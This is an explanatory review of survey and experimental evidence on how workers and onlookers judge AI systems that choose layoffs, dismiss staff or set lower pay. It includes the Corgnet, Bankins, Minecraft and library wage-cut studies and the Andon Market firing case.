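# How people judge and blame AI systems that fire workers, choose layoffs or lower pay

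## What does it mean for an AI system to make a harsh decision about a worker?

Employers have always used rules and scores to manage staff, but they now hand more of that work to software. It sets shifts, assigns tasks, rates performance and, in some firms, helps decide who loses their job or is paid less. Researchers call the use of software to assign, rate, pay or discipline workers algorithmic management. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, traces the term to a 2015 study of ride-hailing platforms, where an app took over much of a supervisor's role. The practice has since spread to conventional workplaces, and banks and transport firms are among the heaviest users.

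An "AI decision-maker" is any software that makes or recommends a decision about a worker. It can be a fixed rule (such as ranking everyone by sales and cutting the lowest ten), a statistical model that predicts how well each person will perform, or a chatbot into which a manager pastes staff records. A harsh decision takes something away from the worker. A layoff cuts jobs for business reasons, a firing ends one person's job for conduct or performance, and "dismissal" covers both. A pay cut reduces a worker's pay without ending the job.

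People disagree about whether it is acceptable for a machine to make harsh decisions about workers, and about who is at fault when one of those decisions goes wrong. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people use the same words for quite different events.

### Four situations that look alike

Take a firm with 100 staff that has decided to cut ten of them.

Suppose the managers load everyone's performance scores, attendance and salary into an AI program. The program ranks all 100 people, and the bottom ten lose their jobs without anyone looking at the list. The AI chooses who goes, but people fixed the number at ten, picked the data and decided that nobody would check the result.

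Now suppose a manager receives the same list before it takes effect and can change it. This is human review, and the AI system is only an adviser. The manager might strike out two names after talking to the team leaders, or might approve all ten in five minutes. She is formally the decision-maker either way, but if she approves everything unread, the program has in effect chosen. A 2021 review by Wood, summarised in *Algorithmic Management*, grades systems by the role they leave for people. Under "conditional" algorithmic management, managers should step in when the system requests it. Under "high", the system runs without needing them, and under "full", they cannot step in.

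European lawmakers have chosen to give little weight to the difference between deciding and advising. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in late 2024 for people who work through digital platforms, covers systems that "take or support" decisions about matters such as earnings or closing a worker's account. As Riso and colleagues point out, this wording makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by adding a person who merely approves the system's output.

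The firm could also use AI only to deliver the news. Managers choose the ten people to lay off, and then a chatbot informs them and answers their questions about severance. Without the chatbot, the same ten people would still lose their jobs. A worker may have good reason to resent hearing the news from a chatbot, but cannot complain that a machine chose whom to lay off.

Finally, AI may be the reason the jobs are gone. The firm buys a program that answers customer queries, ten support posts become unnecessary, and managers select and inform the ten people in the ordinary way. The program has replaced their work without assessing any of them. (Whether the employer's explanation is true is another matter: some firms are cutting jobs although most executives see no productivity gain from AI, according to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026).)

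A single round of layoffs can combine all of these, and workers often cannot tell which one they went through. CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) reports that more than half of laid-off workers believe AI played a role in their job loss, and that most never heard so from their employer. But "played a role" could mean that a program ranked them, replaced them or wrote the email. The 53% figure is therefore evidence of widespread suspicion, but it doesn't show how many people an AI system selected.

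### How often managers use AI in dismissals

The most direct figures come from a July 2026 survey of 1,000 US managers, which the trade publication HR Dive reported. In it, 59% said they use AI when deciding whom to lay off and 58% when deciding whom to fire. Forty-three percent had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision without supervision, including 17% who did so often or all the time. Most (91%) also said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with, but they could do so only if they had read it.

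Among managers who use AI for layoffs, 80% also said they have it consider performance and productivity scores, 57% attendance, 42% salary or cost, 31% frequent sick days or medical leave, and 14% age. In addition, 34% have asked it whether AI could do the person's job, so in those cases the system that advises on the layoff also supplies the reason for it.

These percentages describe only American managers at companies with more than 500 employees who already used AI in decisions about their own staff. A careers website that offers résumé templates commissioned the survey, which excluded everyone else. Managers who never use AI in such decisions can't be using it to choose whom to lay off. So if one in three managers at these companies would have qualified for the survey, the 59% would fall to about one in five of all managers there. The true share who would qualify is unknown. "Use AI to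 help decide" could also mean anything from ranking a whole department to asking a chatbot for a second opinion on one person.

Allwork.Space's *The Human Side Of Human Resources Appears To Be Fading* (2025) reported a careers website's poll in which 66% of managers had used a chatbot to help decide layoffs and nearly 20% often left the final decision to it. The figures are weak evidence because the article gave no sample size or method.

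A survey by SHRM, the US association for human resources (HR) staff, points to much lower use. SHRM questioned 1,908 HR staff in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and only 39% worked in organisations that had adopted AI in HR. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%, while labour and employee relations was among the areas with the least adoption. Both findings may be roughly right, because SHRM's respondents described what their departments had adopted. That would probably not include a line manager who consults ChatGPT alone before a layoff meeting.

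Official surveys are larger and better designed, but they measure practices related to dismissal rather than dismissal itself. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Across those countries, 23% reported that their firms had software to reward good performance, and 14% reported software to sanction poor performance. Not all of that software is AI, and the OECD did not include dismissal among the 15 uses it asked about.

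*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 70,316 people across the EU. The survey covered eight practices that automatic systems might carry out "with little or no human input". The closest to dismissal was losing shifts because of a low performance score. Seven percent of workers said this could happen to them automatically, ranging from 1% in Finland to 16% in Spain. Workers paid by the hour lose pay when a shift is cancelled, so this figure is directly relevant to harsh decisions, even though the workers keep their jobs.

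Other published numbers seem to contradict these figures. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, also cites an OECD figure that eight in ten companies manage staff with an automated tool. Most of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Riso and colleagues compared the main surveys and found that some researchers ask employers and others ask workers, some count any digital tool and others count only automatic ones, and some mention AI by name, which may push the answers up. In a 2024 Eurobarometer poll that mentioned AI, 21% of EU residents said that digital technologies had often or always been used to assess performance, including sanctions and rewards, at their current or a previous workplace.

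None of these official surveys measures how often AI picks the people who lose their jobs. Many managers who use AI on staff matters probably also use it for dismissals, mostly for advice, but there seems to be no sound estimate of what share of all dismissals involves AI.

### Fairness, legitimacy, blame and liability

In the OECD's survey of managers, the most common worry about these tools was unclear accountability after a wrong decision, which 28% of managers who used them reported. "Accountability" and "fairness" each cover several ideas that the research treats separately.

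Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, divide fairness at work into the usual three kinds. Procedural justice concerns how the employer reached the decision, distributive justice concerns who got what, and interactional justice concerns how the employer treated the person during the process, including whether anyone gave an honest and adequate explanation. All three are perceptions, so workers can see a statistically sound procedure as unfair.

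The table applies these and four further terms to one of the ten people in the example, a woman in the firm's warehouse.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice | The perceived fairness of how the decision-maker reached the decision | She objects that the program counted her sick days against her |
| Distributive justice | The perceived fairness of who got what | She objects that a colleague with a worse record kept his job |
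| Interactional justice | The perception that the employer showed respect and gave a proper explanation | She objects that the news came in a two-line automatic message |
| Legitimacy | The belief that the decision-maker had the right to decide and decided in an acceptable way | She thinks that only a person may end someone's employment, however good the ranking |
| Causal responsibility | Having helped to bring the outcome about | A clerk's typing error lowered her attendance score and put her in the bottom ten |
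| Blame | A judgement that someone is at fault for a bad outcome | Her colleagues fault the manager who approved the list without reading it |
| Liability | A legal duty to answer for harm, for example by paying for it | A court orders the firm to compensate her |

One of these judgements can hold without the others. The clerk caused the error, but most people would not blame the clerk much for an honest mistake. The firm may owe compensation even if no individual in it behaved badly. The program helped to cause the dismissal, but it is far from clear that blaming a program makes sense. Some philosophers think such cases can leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems fitting although no person meets the conditions for it.

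These distinctions also matter for interpreting the experiments. One team may ask participants whether a decision was fair, another whether the company had the right to make it, and a third who deserves the blame. The answers can differ without contradicting each other. The woman in the warehouse could believe that the ranking was accurate, that no machine should have made the final decision, and that her manager is to blame.

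### What experiments can and cannot show

Researchers cannot fire people at random to study their reactions, so most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read randomly varied versions of an imagined case and rate it.

In Bankins and colleagues' study, for example, participants imagined working for Triton, a fictitious professional services firm, and read up to three short scenarios each. The 24 scenarios differed in who decided (a manager or "an AI algorithm"), whether the outcome was good or bad for the employee, and what the decision was about: hiring, training, work allocation, performance bonuses, promotion or firing. The human and AI versions mentioned the same employee data, so a difference in ratings should come from who decided and not from the evidence behind the decision. The study recruited 638 North Americans and excluded the 192 who failed at least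 one attention check, which left 446.

Random assignment lets researchers using this method conclude that the word "algorithm" caused a difference in ratings. A survey of workers who really lost their jobs could not establish this, because firms that use AI differ from other firms in many other ways. But participants in these experiments lose nothing, and they may be poor judges of how they would feel if they lost a job or pay.

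Small differences in wording can also change who seems to be making the decision. Bankins and colleagues treat the algorithm as the decision-maker, but their sample scenario says that it analysed the data and that the employee is "recommended" or "not recommended" for training, and they label the firing cases "firing recommended" and "firing not recommended". A reader could easily picture a manager who still has to approve the recommendation, which would make the AI an adviser. Firing was also only one of six kinds of decision in the study, and the main analysis pools them all. The researchers found no significant differences among the six, which is some reassurance, but this is still weaker evidence about firing than a study of dismissal alone would provide.

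Incentivised experiments are less artificial because they put real money at stake. In a typical design, a participant earns a wage for a short task, a person or a program sets the wage, and the researchers record whether the participant accepts it, works less hard, or gives up some earnings to punish whoever is responsible. Behaviour that costs participants money is harder to dismiss as idle opinion. But the sums are usually small and the relationship lasts minutes, so this method can come fairly close to reproducing a pay cut but not the loss of a career, a circle of colleagues or the means to pay the rent.

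Neither method specifies whether the judgement comes from an affected worker or an onlooker, and their situations differ. The worker has just suffered the outcome, and Bankins and colleagues describe research on outcome bias, the tendency to think a decision was better made when it turned out well and worse made when it turned out badly. This bias can grow when people have little other information, as is usually the case for someone who has just received a layoff notice. An onlooker has no job at stake and, in an experiment, often learns more about how the firm chose than a real employee would.

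Still, people often object to AI firing workers even when they are not directly involved. Euronews (2025) reported a poll in which 67% of EU respondents favoured using AI to keep workers safe, but only 16% favoured using it to fire people automatically. Support for automatic firing reached 33% in Poland. These respondents were judging a general principle rather than a particular worker's case or its outcome. The participants who imagined working at Triton fall between these onlookers and workers who have actually been dismissed. They took the role of the employee but did not lose their own jobs, so their ratings are closer to a prediction of how a dismissed worker would feel than to a record of it.

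## Do people resent being fired by an algorithm more than being fired by a person?

The limited evidence does not suggest that people generally resent being fired by an algorithm more than being fired by a person. In the experiment that comes closest to a real dismissal, workers reacted worse when a human boss dismissed them than when an algorithm did. People who only imagined getting bad news at work judged the algorithm more harshly in some respects but not all.

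Most research on AI in personnel decisions concerns matters other than dismissal, especially hiring. Strobel's (2025) list of earlier work on the subject has two studies of hiring and one of dismissal, by the economist Brice Corgnet.

### Dismissals in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals*, Corgnet (2023) had either a human boss or an algorithm dismiss one of two workers. The algorithm was a fixed rule that dismissed the less productive worker, while human bosses could dismiss either worker. Performance metrics and questionnaires showed that dismissed workers reacted more negatively to human bosses than to the algorithm across a broad range of tasks.

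These workers went through a dismissal, though a minor one, so they did not have to guess how they would feel. The finding rests on performance metrics as well as on what people said about their feelings.

Spite, which economists define as a willingness to make someone else worse off without gaining anything oneself, made the reaction to human bosses stronger. This may be because part of a dismissed worker's anger depends on having a person to direct it at, and wishing harm on a sorting rule brings little satisfaction. Corgnet concludes that algorithms could help reduce negative reactions to dismissals.

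That conclusion needs a large qualification, because the algorithm and the bosses decided differently. Suppose Ana and Ben type addresses into a database, and Ana completes 50 while Ben completes 40. The algorithm dismisses whoever completes fewer, so Ben is dismissed and can see exactly why. A boss may also dismiss Ben, but Ben knows that the boss could have kept him, so he may wonder whether the 40 addresses were the real reason. Or the boss may dismiss Ana, which the algorithm would never do, and she would then have reason to resent losing her place to someone who did less work.

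This alone could produce a result like Corgnet's. Imagine 100 such pairs, with invented numbers, and assume that workers don't care whether a person or a machine decides. Less productive workers rate their anger at 5 out of 10 when dismissed, and more productive workers rate theirs at 9. The algorithm dismisses the less productive worker in every pair, so average anger is 5. If human bosses dismiss the more productive worker in 25 pairs, average anger under them is 6. Workers would seem to resent human bosses more, even though they don't care who decides. A researcher could compare only the less productive workers in each group, which would remove Ana's grievance but not Ben's suspicion.

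An experimenter would need two more groups to separate the effect of who decides from the effect of the rule. In one, a human boss would be required to dismiss the less productive worker. In the other, an algorithm would choose by a rule that was unrelated to output or unknown to the workers. If workers took dismissal by the rule-bound boss as calmly as dismissal by Corgnet's algorithm, the clear rule would explain the result, and the use of an algorithm would matter little.

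Corgnet's comparison of a fixed rule with a manager's discretion fits the choice facing a firm that would rank its staff only by output, but algorithms in real dismissals have used other rules. ESCP's *You have just been laid off by an algorithm* describes how Meta laid off sixty contractors whom an algorithm had picked at random. Under random selection, Ana is as likely to be fired as Ben. The article also mentions the Russian software firm Xsolla, which dismissed 150 employees it deemed "unengaged and unproductive". Some of the American managers who use AI for layoffs have it consider sick leave or age. Corgnet's experiment gives no reason to think that workers would take such dismissals calmly.

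### Imagined bad news at Triton

This problem does not arise in the vignette experiment by Bankins and colleagues, where the manager and the algorithm had the same employee data. After each scenario at the fictitious firm Triton, participants answered questions about respect, trust, dehumanisation and role fit. The respect questions measured interactional justice, for example whether the decision-maker had treated participants with dignity. The researchers used "dehumanisation" to mean feeling treated like an object by the decision-maker. They measured role fit with a single question about how appropriate it was for a manager or an algorithm to make this decision, which is close to the first half of legitimacy, the right to decide.

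The table gives the average ratings. High scores are good for the decision-maker except in the row on feeling like an object.

| Measure and scale | Manager, bad outcome | AI, bad outcome | Manager, good outcome | AI, good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect (1–5) | 3.06 | 2.92 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.78 | 3.31 |
| Feeling like an object (1–5) | 3.05 | 3.62 | 2.53 | 3.42 |
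| Role fit (1–7) | 4.55 | 3.54 | 5.49 | 4.41 |

After a bad outcome, participants trusted the algorithm less than the manager, thought it less suited to the decision and felt more like objects when it decided. The gap in respect was not statistically significant. Because the scales differ, the gaps are easier to compare in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. The gap was about 0.6 standard deviations for feeling like an object, 0.5 for suitability, 0.2 for trust and 0.1 for respect. So participants objected moderately strongly to having an algorithm decide about them at all, but trusted it only slightly less than the manager.

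The similar scores for respect don't show that people felt equally respected. Participants could also explain their answers in writing. About 13% of the points they made about bad AI decisions were that the algorithm had neither respected nor disrespected them, or had been neither fair nor unfair, compared with 3% for bad decisions by managers. Someone who thinks a program cannot show respect has no good answer on a five-point scale and may well choose the middle, which is almost exactly the algorithm's average of 2.92.

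Bad outcomes worsened ratings of the manager more than ratings of the algorithm. Between the good outcome and the bad one, respect fell by 0.82 points for the manager and 0.37 for the algorithm, and trust fell by 0.80 and 0.59. The other two measures also worsened more for the manager. Managers started with better ratings, though, and still ended up level with the algorithm or ahead of it. Bankins and colleagues compared the groups in pairs and did not report a test of whether these drops differ, so this is only a pattern in the averages. Still, it suggests that their results and Corgnet's are less opposed than they first appear. People can be more upset with a human decision-maker, relative to what they expected from one, and still prefer that a human decide.

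The researchers also compared reactions to a good decision from an algorithm with reactions to a bad one from a manager. In the firing scenarios, the good decision was that the algorithm did not recommend firing the employee. Participants gave the algorithm higher scores for respect (3.29 against 3.06) and trust (3.31 against 2.98), while scores for role fit did not differ significantly. For respect and trust, then, the outcome mattered more than who decided. But participants felt more like objects after good news from an algorithm than after bad news from a manager (3.42 against 3.05), so that feeling is unlikely to be just disappointment with the outcome.

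### What people objected to

In their written answers, people complained about different things depending on whether an AI or a manager had decided. Bankins and colleagues sorted the answers into themes and counted how often each came up. For bad AI decisions, 65% of the points were negative about fairness and 21% were positive, compared with 49% and 40% for bad decisions by managers.

The most common complaint about the algorithm was that it had used the wrong data or missed something important, which made up 18% of all points, compared with 7% for managers. Yet both versions listed three objective items, such as the number of sales, and one subjective item, such as a positive contribution to the team. Some participants doubted that a program could judge personality, drive or effort, and one wrote, "I am just a number not a human to it". The next most common complaint was that an algorithm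 should not make the decision, at 14%, compared with 1% for managers.

Managers drew more complaints than the algorithm did about the outcome (19% against 10%), the lack of an explanation (6% against 3%) and bias (3% against 0.3%). Neither gave an explanation, but participants seem to have been more likely to expect one from a manager. One participant thought a manager might have had another agenda, much as Ben in the laboratory might suspect that a boss had reasons other than Ben's output. Hardly anyone suspected the algorithm of bias, although an algorithm can reproduce the biases in its data.

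Participants also tended to praise a decision as based on data when the outcome was good, but were more likely to call the same data irrelevant or incomplete when the outcome was bad. They did this so often that an employee's complaint about bad data is, by itself, weak evidence that the software is faulty, though the employee may be right.

The comparison also somewhat favored the manager. The researchers told participants that the manager was their direct line manager, who was involved in their daily work and so would know them. They described the algorithm only as rules or procedures that an AI system uses to decide what to do, and did not say how it weighed the four items. In Corgnet's laboratory, by contrast, the algorithm followed a very simple rule, and a laboratory boss is usually a stranger.

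### How much of this concerns firing?

The averages in the table combine firing with five other kinds of decision, so missing a training course counts as much as losing a job. Few participants imagined being fired. Of the 1,059 scenarios they rated, 236 were bad decisions by an AI and 272 were bad decisions by a manager. If these were spread evenly over the six kinds of decision, about 40 involved being fired by an algorithm and 45 being fired by a manager. The main comparisons used only the 759 ratings with no missing answers, which leaves roughly 30 of each. With groups that small, researchers can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The gaps between the manager and the algorithm after bad outcomes were all smaller than that, so a separate analysis of firing could easily have missed a real difference.

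The lack of significant differences among the six kinds of decision does not show that the choice between a manager and an algorithm mattered equally for all of them. Bankins and colleagues describe comparing the average rating for firing with the averages for promotion, training and so on. They do not report whether the gap between managers and algorithms was the same size in each case. If people were unusually hostile to firing by an algorithm and unusually understanding of firing by a manager, the two reactions could cancel out. The average for firing would then look ordinary, even though the choice of decider mattered far more than it did for training.

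The experiment therefore cannot show whether people object to an algorithm more, or less, when their job is at stake.

### Newer research and one real firing

In some vignette experiments, people react better to an unfavorable decision from AI than to one from a manager. Chao and Choi (2026) ran six experiments with more than 2,500 participants, including business students in Asia and working adults in the United States and elsewhere. Participants imagined a workplace dispute in which a colleague had taken credit for their work or they had unintentionally caused an accident. A manager or an AI system then decided for or against them, with a bonus or promotion at stake. Participants found favorable decisions fair whoever made them, but they found unfavorable ones fairer when they came from AI, and were more willing to accept them and to keep engaging with later tasks.

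These findings cover only bonuses and promotions, not job losses. Most of the studies in the underlying paper, *For me or against me?*, measured attitudes, and one measured behaviour. The scenarios gave participants a reason to worry about favouritism, since someone had to take sides in a conflict. This may have helped the AI system, because participants saw it as less emotional and more impartial. When Chao and Choi reminded people that algorithms often replicate human biases, the advantage disappeared, and people reacted to bad decisions the same way whether a person or an algorithm had made them.

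These results do not directly contradict Triton's, because fairness is not the same as role fit or feeling treated like an object. A person could think that an algorithm had judged a dispute impartially and still dislike being judged by one. But the results show that people do not always judge a decision more harshly when AI makes it, even when they only imagine the bad news.

There is some evidence that people object more to AI management in principle than when they experience it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 field experiment on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants managed by AI did not differ significantly from those managed by humans in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to continue. Yet in a survey in the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.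 If dismissal works the same way, the Triton ratings may overstate how badly people would react. That is far from certain, since it is easier to get used to a machine that assigns tasks than to one that fires people.

In the best-known real case, an AI manager, Luna, fired an employee of Andon Market, the San Francisco shop it ran. The start-up Andon Labs had set up the shop as an experiment and built Luna on Anthropic's Claude models. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) broke the story in August. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had issued escalating warnings and offered extra training, and Andon Labs thought a human manager would probably have acted sooner.

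It is less clear that Luna made the decision. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that an Andon employee prompted Luna to review a staff handbook it had forgotten, and later told it that the worker had already received warnings. Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. A human team reviewed the recommendation before the worker was fired. By the distinctions in the previous section, Luna was closer to an adviser whom people had led to an answer than to a boss acting alone.

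Ynetnews reports that other employees called working under Luna "nauseating" and "disgusting". They seem to have objected to having an AI boss at all, much like the participants who thought an algorithm unsuited to the decision. Strictness is unlikely to have been their complaint, since the chief executive of Andon Labs blamed Luna's lenient management for part of the shop's loss of nearly $40,000. But these remarks come from a few people Luna did not fire, and they are about working for an AI manager. Without a similar shop under a human manager for comparison, it is unclear from this case whether the firing caused more resentment than one by a human would have.

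### Anger at a boss and objections to a machine

"Resentment" can mean anger at whoever made the decision, or the belief that this decision-maker had no right to make it. Corgnet's findings bear mainly on anger, and the human boss did worse. The clearest results at Triton concern the right to decide and the feeling of being treated as an object, and the algorithm did worse on both. The same person could react in both ways. Ben might go home less angry because a rule chose him and no one had singled him out, while still believing that no employer should let a rule end someone's job.

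The two experiments do not show that dismissed people generally resent an algorithm more, and they give employers little reason to expect that automating dismissals will make people take them better. Workers in the laboratory reacted more calmly to an algorithm that applied a rule they could understand and used a measure of their own output, when the alternative was a human with complete freedom to choose. An employee who loses her job to an undisclosed score has none of those reasons to be calm, and she could easily make the most common complaint at Triton, that the algorithm used the wrong data.

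It is still unclear how much the machine itself matters, apart from the rule it follows. No published experiment seems to have had a boss and an algorithm dismiss workers by the same rule and then measured how those workers reacted.

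## Do workers accept lower pay from an AI manager?

Workers can respond to a pay cut by working less, working carelessly or leaving. There is good evidence that they do some of this when a human employer makes the cut, but less evidence about how they respond to an AI. In the main experiment, workers under one AI manager earned about 40% less in bonuses than workers under human managers, but did not find their ratings any less fair. Under a second AI manager, which paid even less, both perceived fairness and motivation fell. Neither result shows that workers would accept a pay cut from an AI system, because these workers never found out what a human would have paid them.

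### When people cut pay

For *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2010), Kube, Maréchal and Puppe hired 68 people to catalogue a university library in Germany. Posters had advertised a one-day job at a projected wage of €15 an hour. When the workers arrived, a research assistant told some of them that they would earn €10 instead and others €20, without giving a reason. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment, but knew the job wouldn't lead to another, so they had no need to impress the employer to get more work.

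Workers who received the expected €15 entered an average of 219 books each. Those who received €10 entered 47 fewer, a drop of 21%, and the gap lasted all six hours. Raising pay to €20 did not change output. The workers on €10 were more accurate (90% of their entries were free of errors, compared with 84%), so they produced only about 16% fewer correct entries. Although the cut damaged morale, it saved the university money, at least for one day, because the wage was a third lower and each book cost about 35 euro cents to enter instead of 41.

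Student helpers at German universities usually earned about €8 an hour, so €10 was not low. The workers were probably reacting to getting less than they expected rather than to the wage itself.

A good explanation can soften workers' reaction to a pay cut. In *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, Chen and Horton paid MTurk workers 10 cents a paragraph to type out blurred text. After three paragraphs, they offered some workers 3 cents for a fourth, and 41% accepted, compared with 74% of the workers who could continue at 10 cents.

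Some people may have refused because 3 cents was not worth the effort, but the reason given for the offer also mattered. Chen and Horton kept the offer at 3 cents and varied the reason they gave for it. When they told workers that people do the task much faster after three paragraphs, 68% accepted. When they said that some other workers were willing to do it for 3 cents, 64% accepted. When they admitted that they wanted the work done for as little money as possible, only 30% accepted. Workers who cared only about the money would have ignored these reasons. The groups had just 17 to 25 people each, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But when the groups were combined, the two reasonable explanations raised acceptance by about 31 percentage points compared with a selfish reason or none, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

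Chen and Horton showed another group of 26 workers the fourth paragraph without asking whether they wanted to continue. It was clearly labelled as paying 3 cents, and there was a button for leaving. All 26 workers typed it, a higher share than among the workers who were given the choice to continue at the old rate. Some may have feared losing the money they had already earned. Still, people seem much more likely to go along with lower pay when nobody presents it as a decision. No AI was involved in this result.

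People in permanent jobs have more to lose by quitting, so they may protest in other ways. Chen and Horton describe research in which New Jersey police forces closed fewer cases for several months after losing a pay dispute. They also describe a study in which employee theft rose at two factories after a temporary 15% pay cut. Theft rose less at the factory where the chief executive spent over an hour explaining the cut and answering questions.

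### Lower pay in Minecraft

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a small workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The 382 workers already played the game. In each of three ten-minute rounds, they tried to make an iron pickaxe, which requires making simpler tools first. A manager then rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating set their bonus at 0, 20 or 50 cents.

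The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager:

- a human, who was another participant and had finished the training session early
- a human who saw a recommendation from the rule-based AI before giving each rating
- a rule-based AI, which measured how quickly the worker moved through the steps towards an iron pickaxe
- a decision-tree AI, which sorted workers by a series of tests derived from the ratings of people who had watched videos of the game

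Workers under either kind of human manager saw a human figure and a label stating that their manager was a human player. Workers under either AI manager saw a robot and a label stating that their manager was an AI program.

The table shows how often each rating was given and the resulting average bonus. For example, 32% of human managers' ratings earned workers 20 cents and 46% earned them 50 cents, which gives an average of about 29 cents across all ratings. The last row shows how workers rated their own skill before they started and what they would have earned on those ratings.

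| Who rated | Beginner (0¢) | Intermediate (20¢) | Advanced (50¢) | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |
| Workers themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28¢ |

The rule-based AI paid less because it almost never gave the top rating. But it rated fewer workers as beginners than the human managers did, so fewer went without a bonus. It rated most workers as intermediate, which is how most had described themselves. Compared with human managers, it was less likely to rate people above their own estimate, but not clearly more likely to rate them below it. The decision-tree AI gave the top rating just as rarely and rated nearly half of its workers as beginners, who got no bonus for the round.

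After each rating, workers answered six questions about procedural and distributive justice. In every round, they also rated their enjoyment, effort, freedom of choice and feeling of pressure, and the researchers combined these scores into a measure of motivation. The next table shows how each group differed from the workers under ordinary human managers. The units are probably standard deviations, since the 11-cent gap in pay appears as 0.68 in the same kind of analysis. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of differences that fit the data reasonably well.

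| Manager | Difference in fairness | Difference in motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI advice | −0.31 (−0.63 to 0.01) | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.08) |
| Rule-based AI | 0.00 (−0.33 to 0.33) | −0.07 (−0.20 to 0.05) |
| Decision-tree AI | −0.41 (−0.70 to −0.11) | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) |

Workers under the rule-based AI earned much less than workers under humans but rated their treatment as equally fair on average. Dong and colleagues attribute this to workers reacting less strongly to disappointment under the AI. Under human managers, workers who got the rating they had given themselves scored fairness 0.72 higher than workers who got a lower one. Under the rule-based AI, the gap was 0.31. Workers also gave the AI less credit when it rated them better than they had expected. The researchers suggest that people see an algorithm as more objective and its decisions as less intentional, so they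 take less offence.

The estimated effect on fairness was zero, but the confidence interval does not rule out a drop of up to a third of a standard deviation. The motivation results are a bigger problem for the paper's title. The estimate for the rule-based AI was half as large as the one for the decision-tree AI, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The rule-based AI may have had no effect on motivation, or it may have reduced motivation about as much as the decision-tree AI did.

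It is also unclear why the decision-tree AI provoked a worse reaction. It paid less, told far more people that they were beginners, and judged them by a different method, and any of these differences could have contributed. Both AI managers had the same label, so the label cannot explain the difference. Knowing that the manager is an AI is therefore not enough to keep workers calm about low ratings.

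### Was this "silent exploitation"?

Dong and colleagues consider their results bad news. Workers' anger normally limits how little employers can pay them. If workers react less strongly to an AI manager, an employer could use one to pay them less without anyone protesting. The researchers call this "silent exploitation".

The argument is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. The Minecraft workers knew what each rating was worth and how good they thought they were, but they did not know that a human manager would probably have paid them more. Only the researchers could see the 40% gap, so the workers received lower pay but not a cut from a wage they knew. In contrast, the library workers had expected €15 and learned they would get €10, and the MTurk workers had just earned 10 cents for the task that now paid 3. The Minecraft workers might have been just as calm if a human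 manager had quietly given everyone an intermediate rating. The 26 MTurk workers who typed the fourth paragraph without complaint are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

The sums were also small. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, plus bonuses. Over three rounds, an average worker would have earned about $8.68 in total under a human manager and $8.34 under the rule-based AI, or 4% less. The 34-cent difference may have been too small to upset people.

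Whether the AI managers underpaid anyone depends on whether the human managers paid the right amount. The human managers paid close to what workers would have earned by rating themselves, but people are not always good judges of their own skill. The human managers also received 50 cents a round whatever ratings they gave, so being generous cost them nothing. A supervisor with a limited bonus budget would probably have given fewer top ratings, which would have narrowed the gap between human and AI pay.

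Dong and colleagues acknowledge further limits: their workers were 26 years old on average and 70% male, the experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and workers could not talk to each other. The last limit matters a great deal for a claim about silence, because employees often discover that they are underpaid by comparing pay. A worker who learned that colleagues under a human manager were earning 60% more for the same work might well become angry, and could blame the employer even if an algorithm had done the rating.

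The experiment also did not let workers accept or refuse the pay. Workers reported their own motivation, and the researchers did not report whether those under AI made pickaxes faster or slower. *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023) includes a more direct measure, but it is a research plan that two anonymous authors registered before collecting data, so it has no results. An algorithm or a member of staff would assign people to a better-paid or worse-paid task, and the researchers would then ask them whether they wanted more work from the same source, and at what wage.

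The rest of the argument is still worrying, because workers who cannot see what others earn, and who assume that a score is objective, may not notice that they are losing money. That would give an employer a reason to hide both the scores and the pay of other workers.

### How hard people work when software sets the terms

Other experiments measured what workers did as well as what they said. None cut anyone's pay, but they test whether people keep working as hard when their ratings of motivation and fairness hold steady.

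In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, 244 participants, nearly all students, earned money by moving sliders on a screen to the exact midpoint. Another participant played the employer and earned the same amount for each correct slider. In each of five rounds, either the employer or an algorithm decided whether to impose a minimum number of correct sliders. If the minimum was 26, a worker who placed 25 correctly earned nothing, while the employer still earned money for all 25. The algorithm's choice was equivalent to a coin flip, but workers did not know this.

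Workers placed about two more sliders, on an average of 28, when human employers imposed a minimum than when those employers chose not to. A minimum imposed by the algorithm did not detectably change output. Yet workers under human employers reported that a minimum made them less motivated (3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 without one), while workers under the algorithm reported almost no difference. Because the workers who felt less motivated by a minimum also produced more under it, the self-reported motivation in Minecraft is weak evidence about how much work an employer would get.

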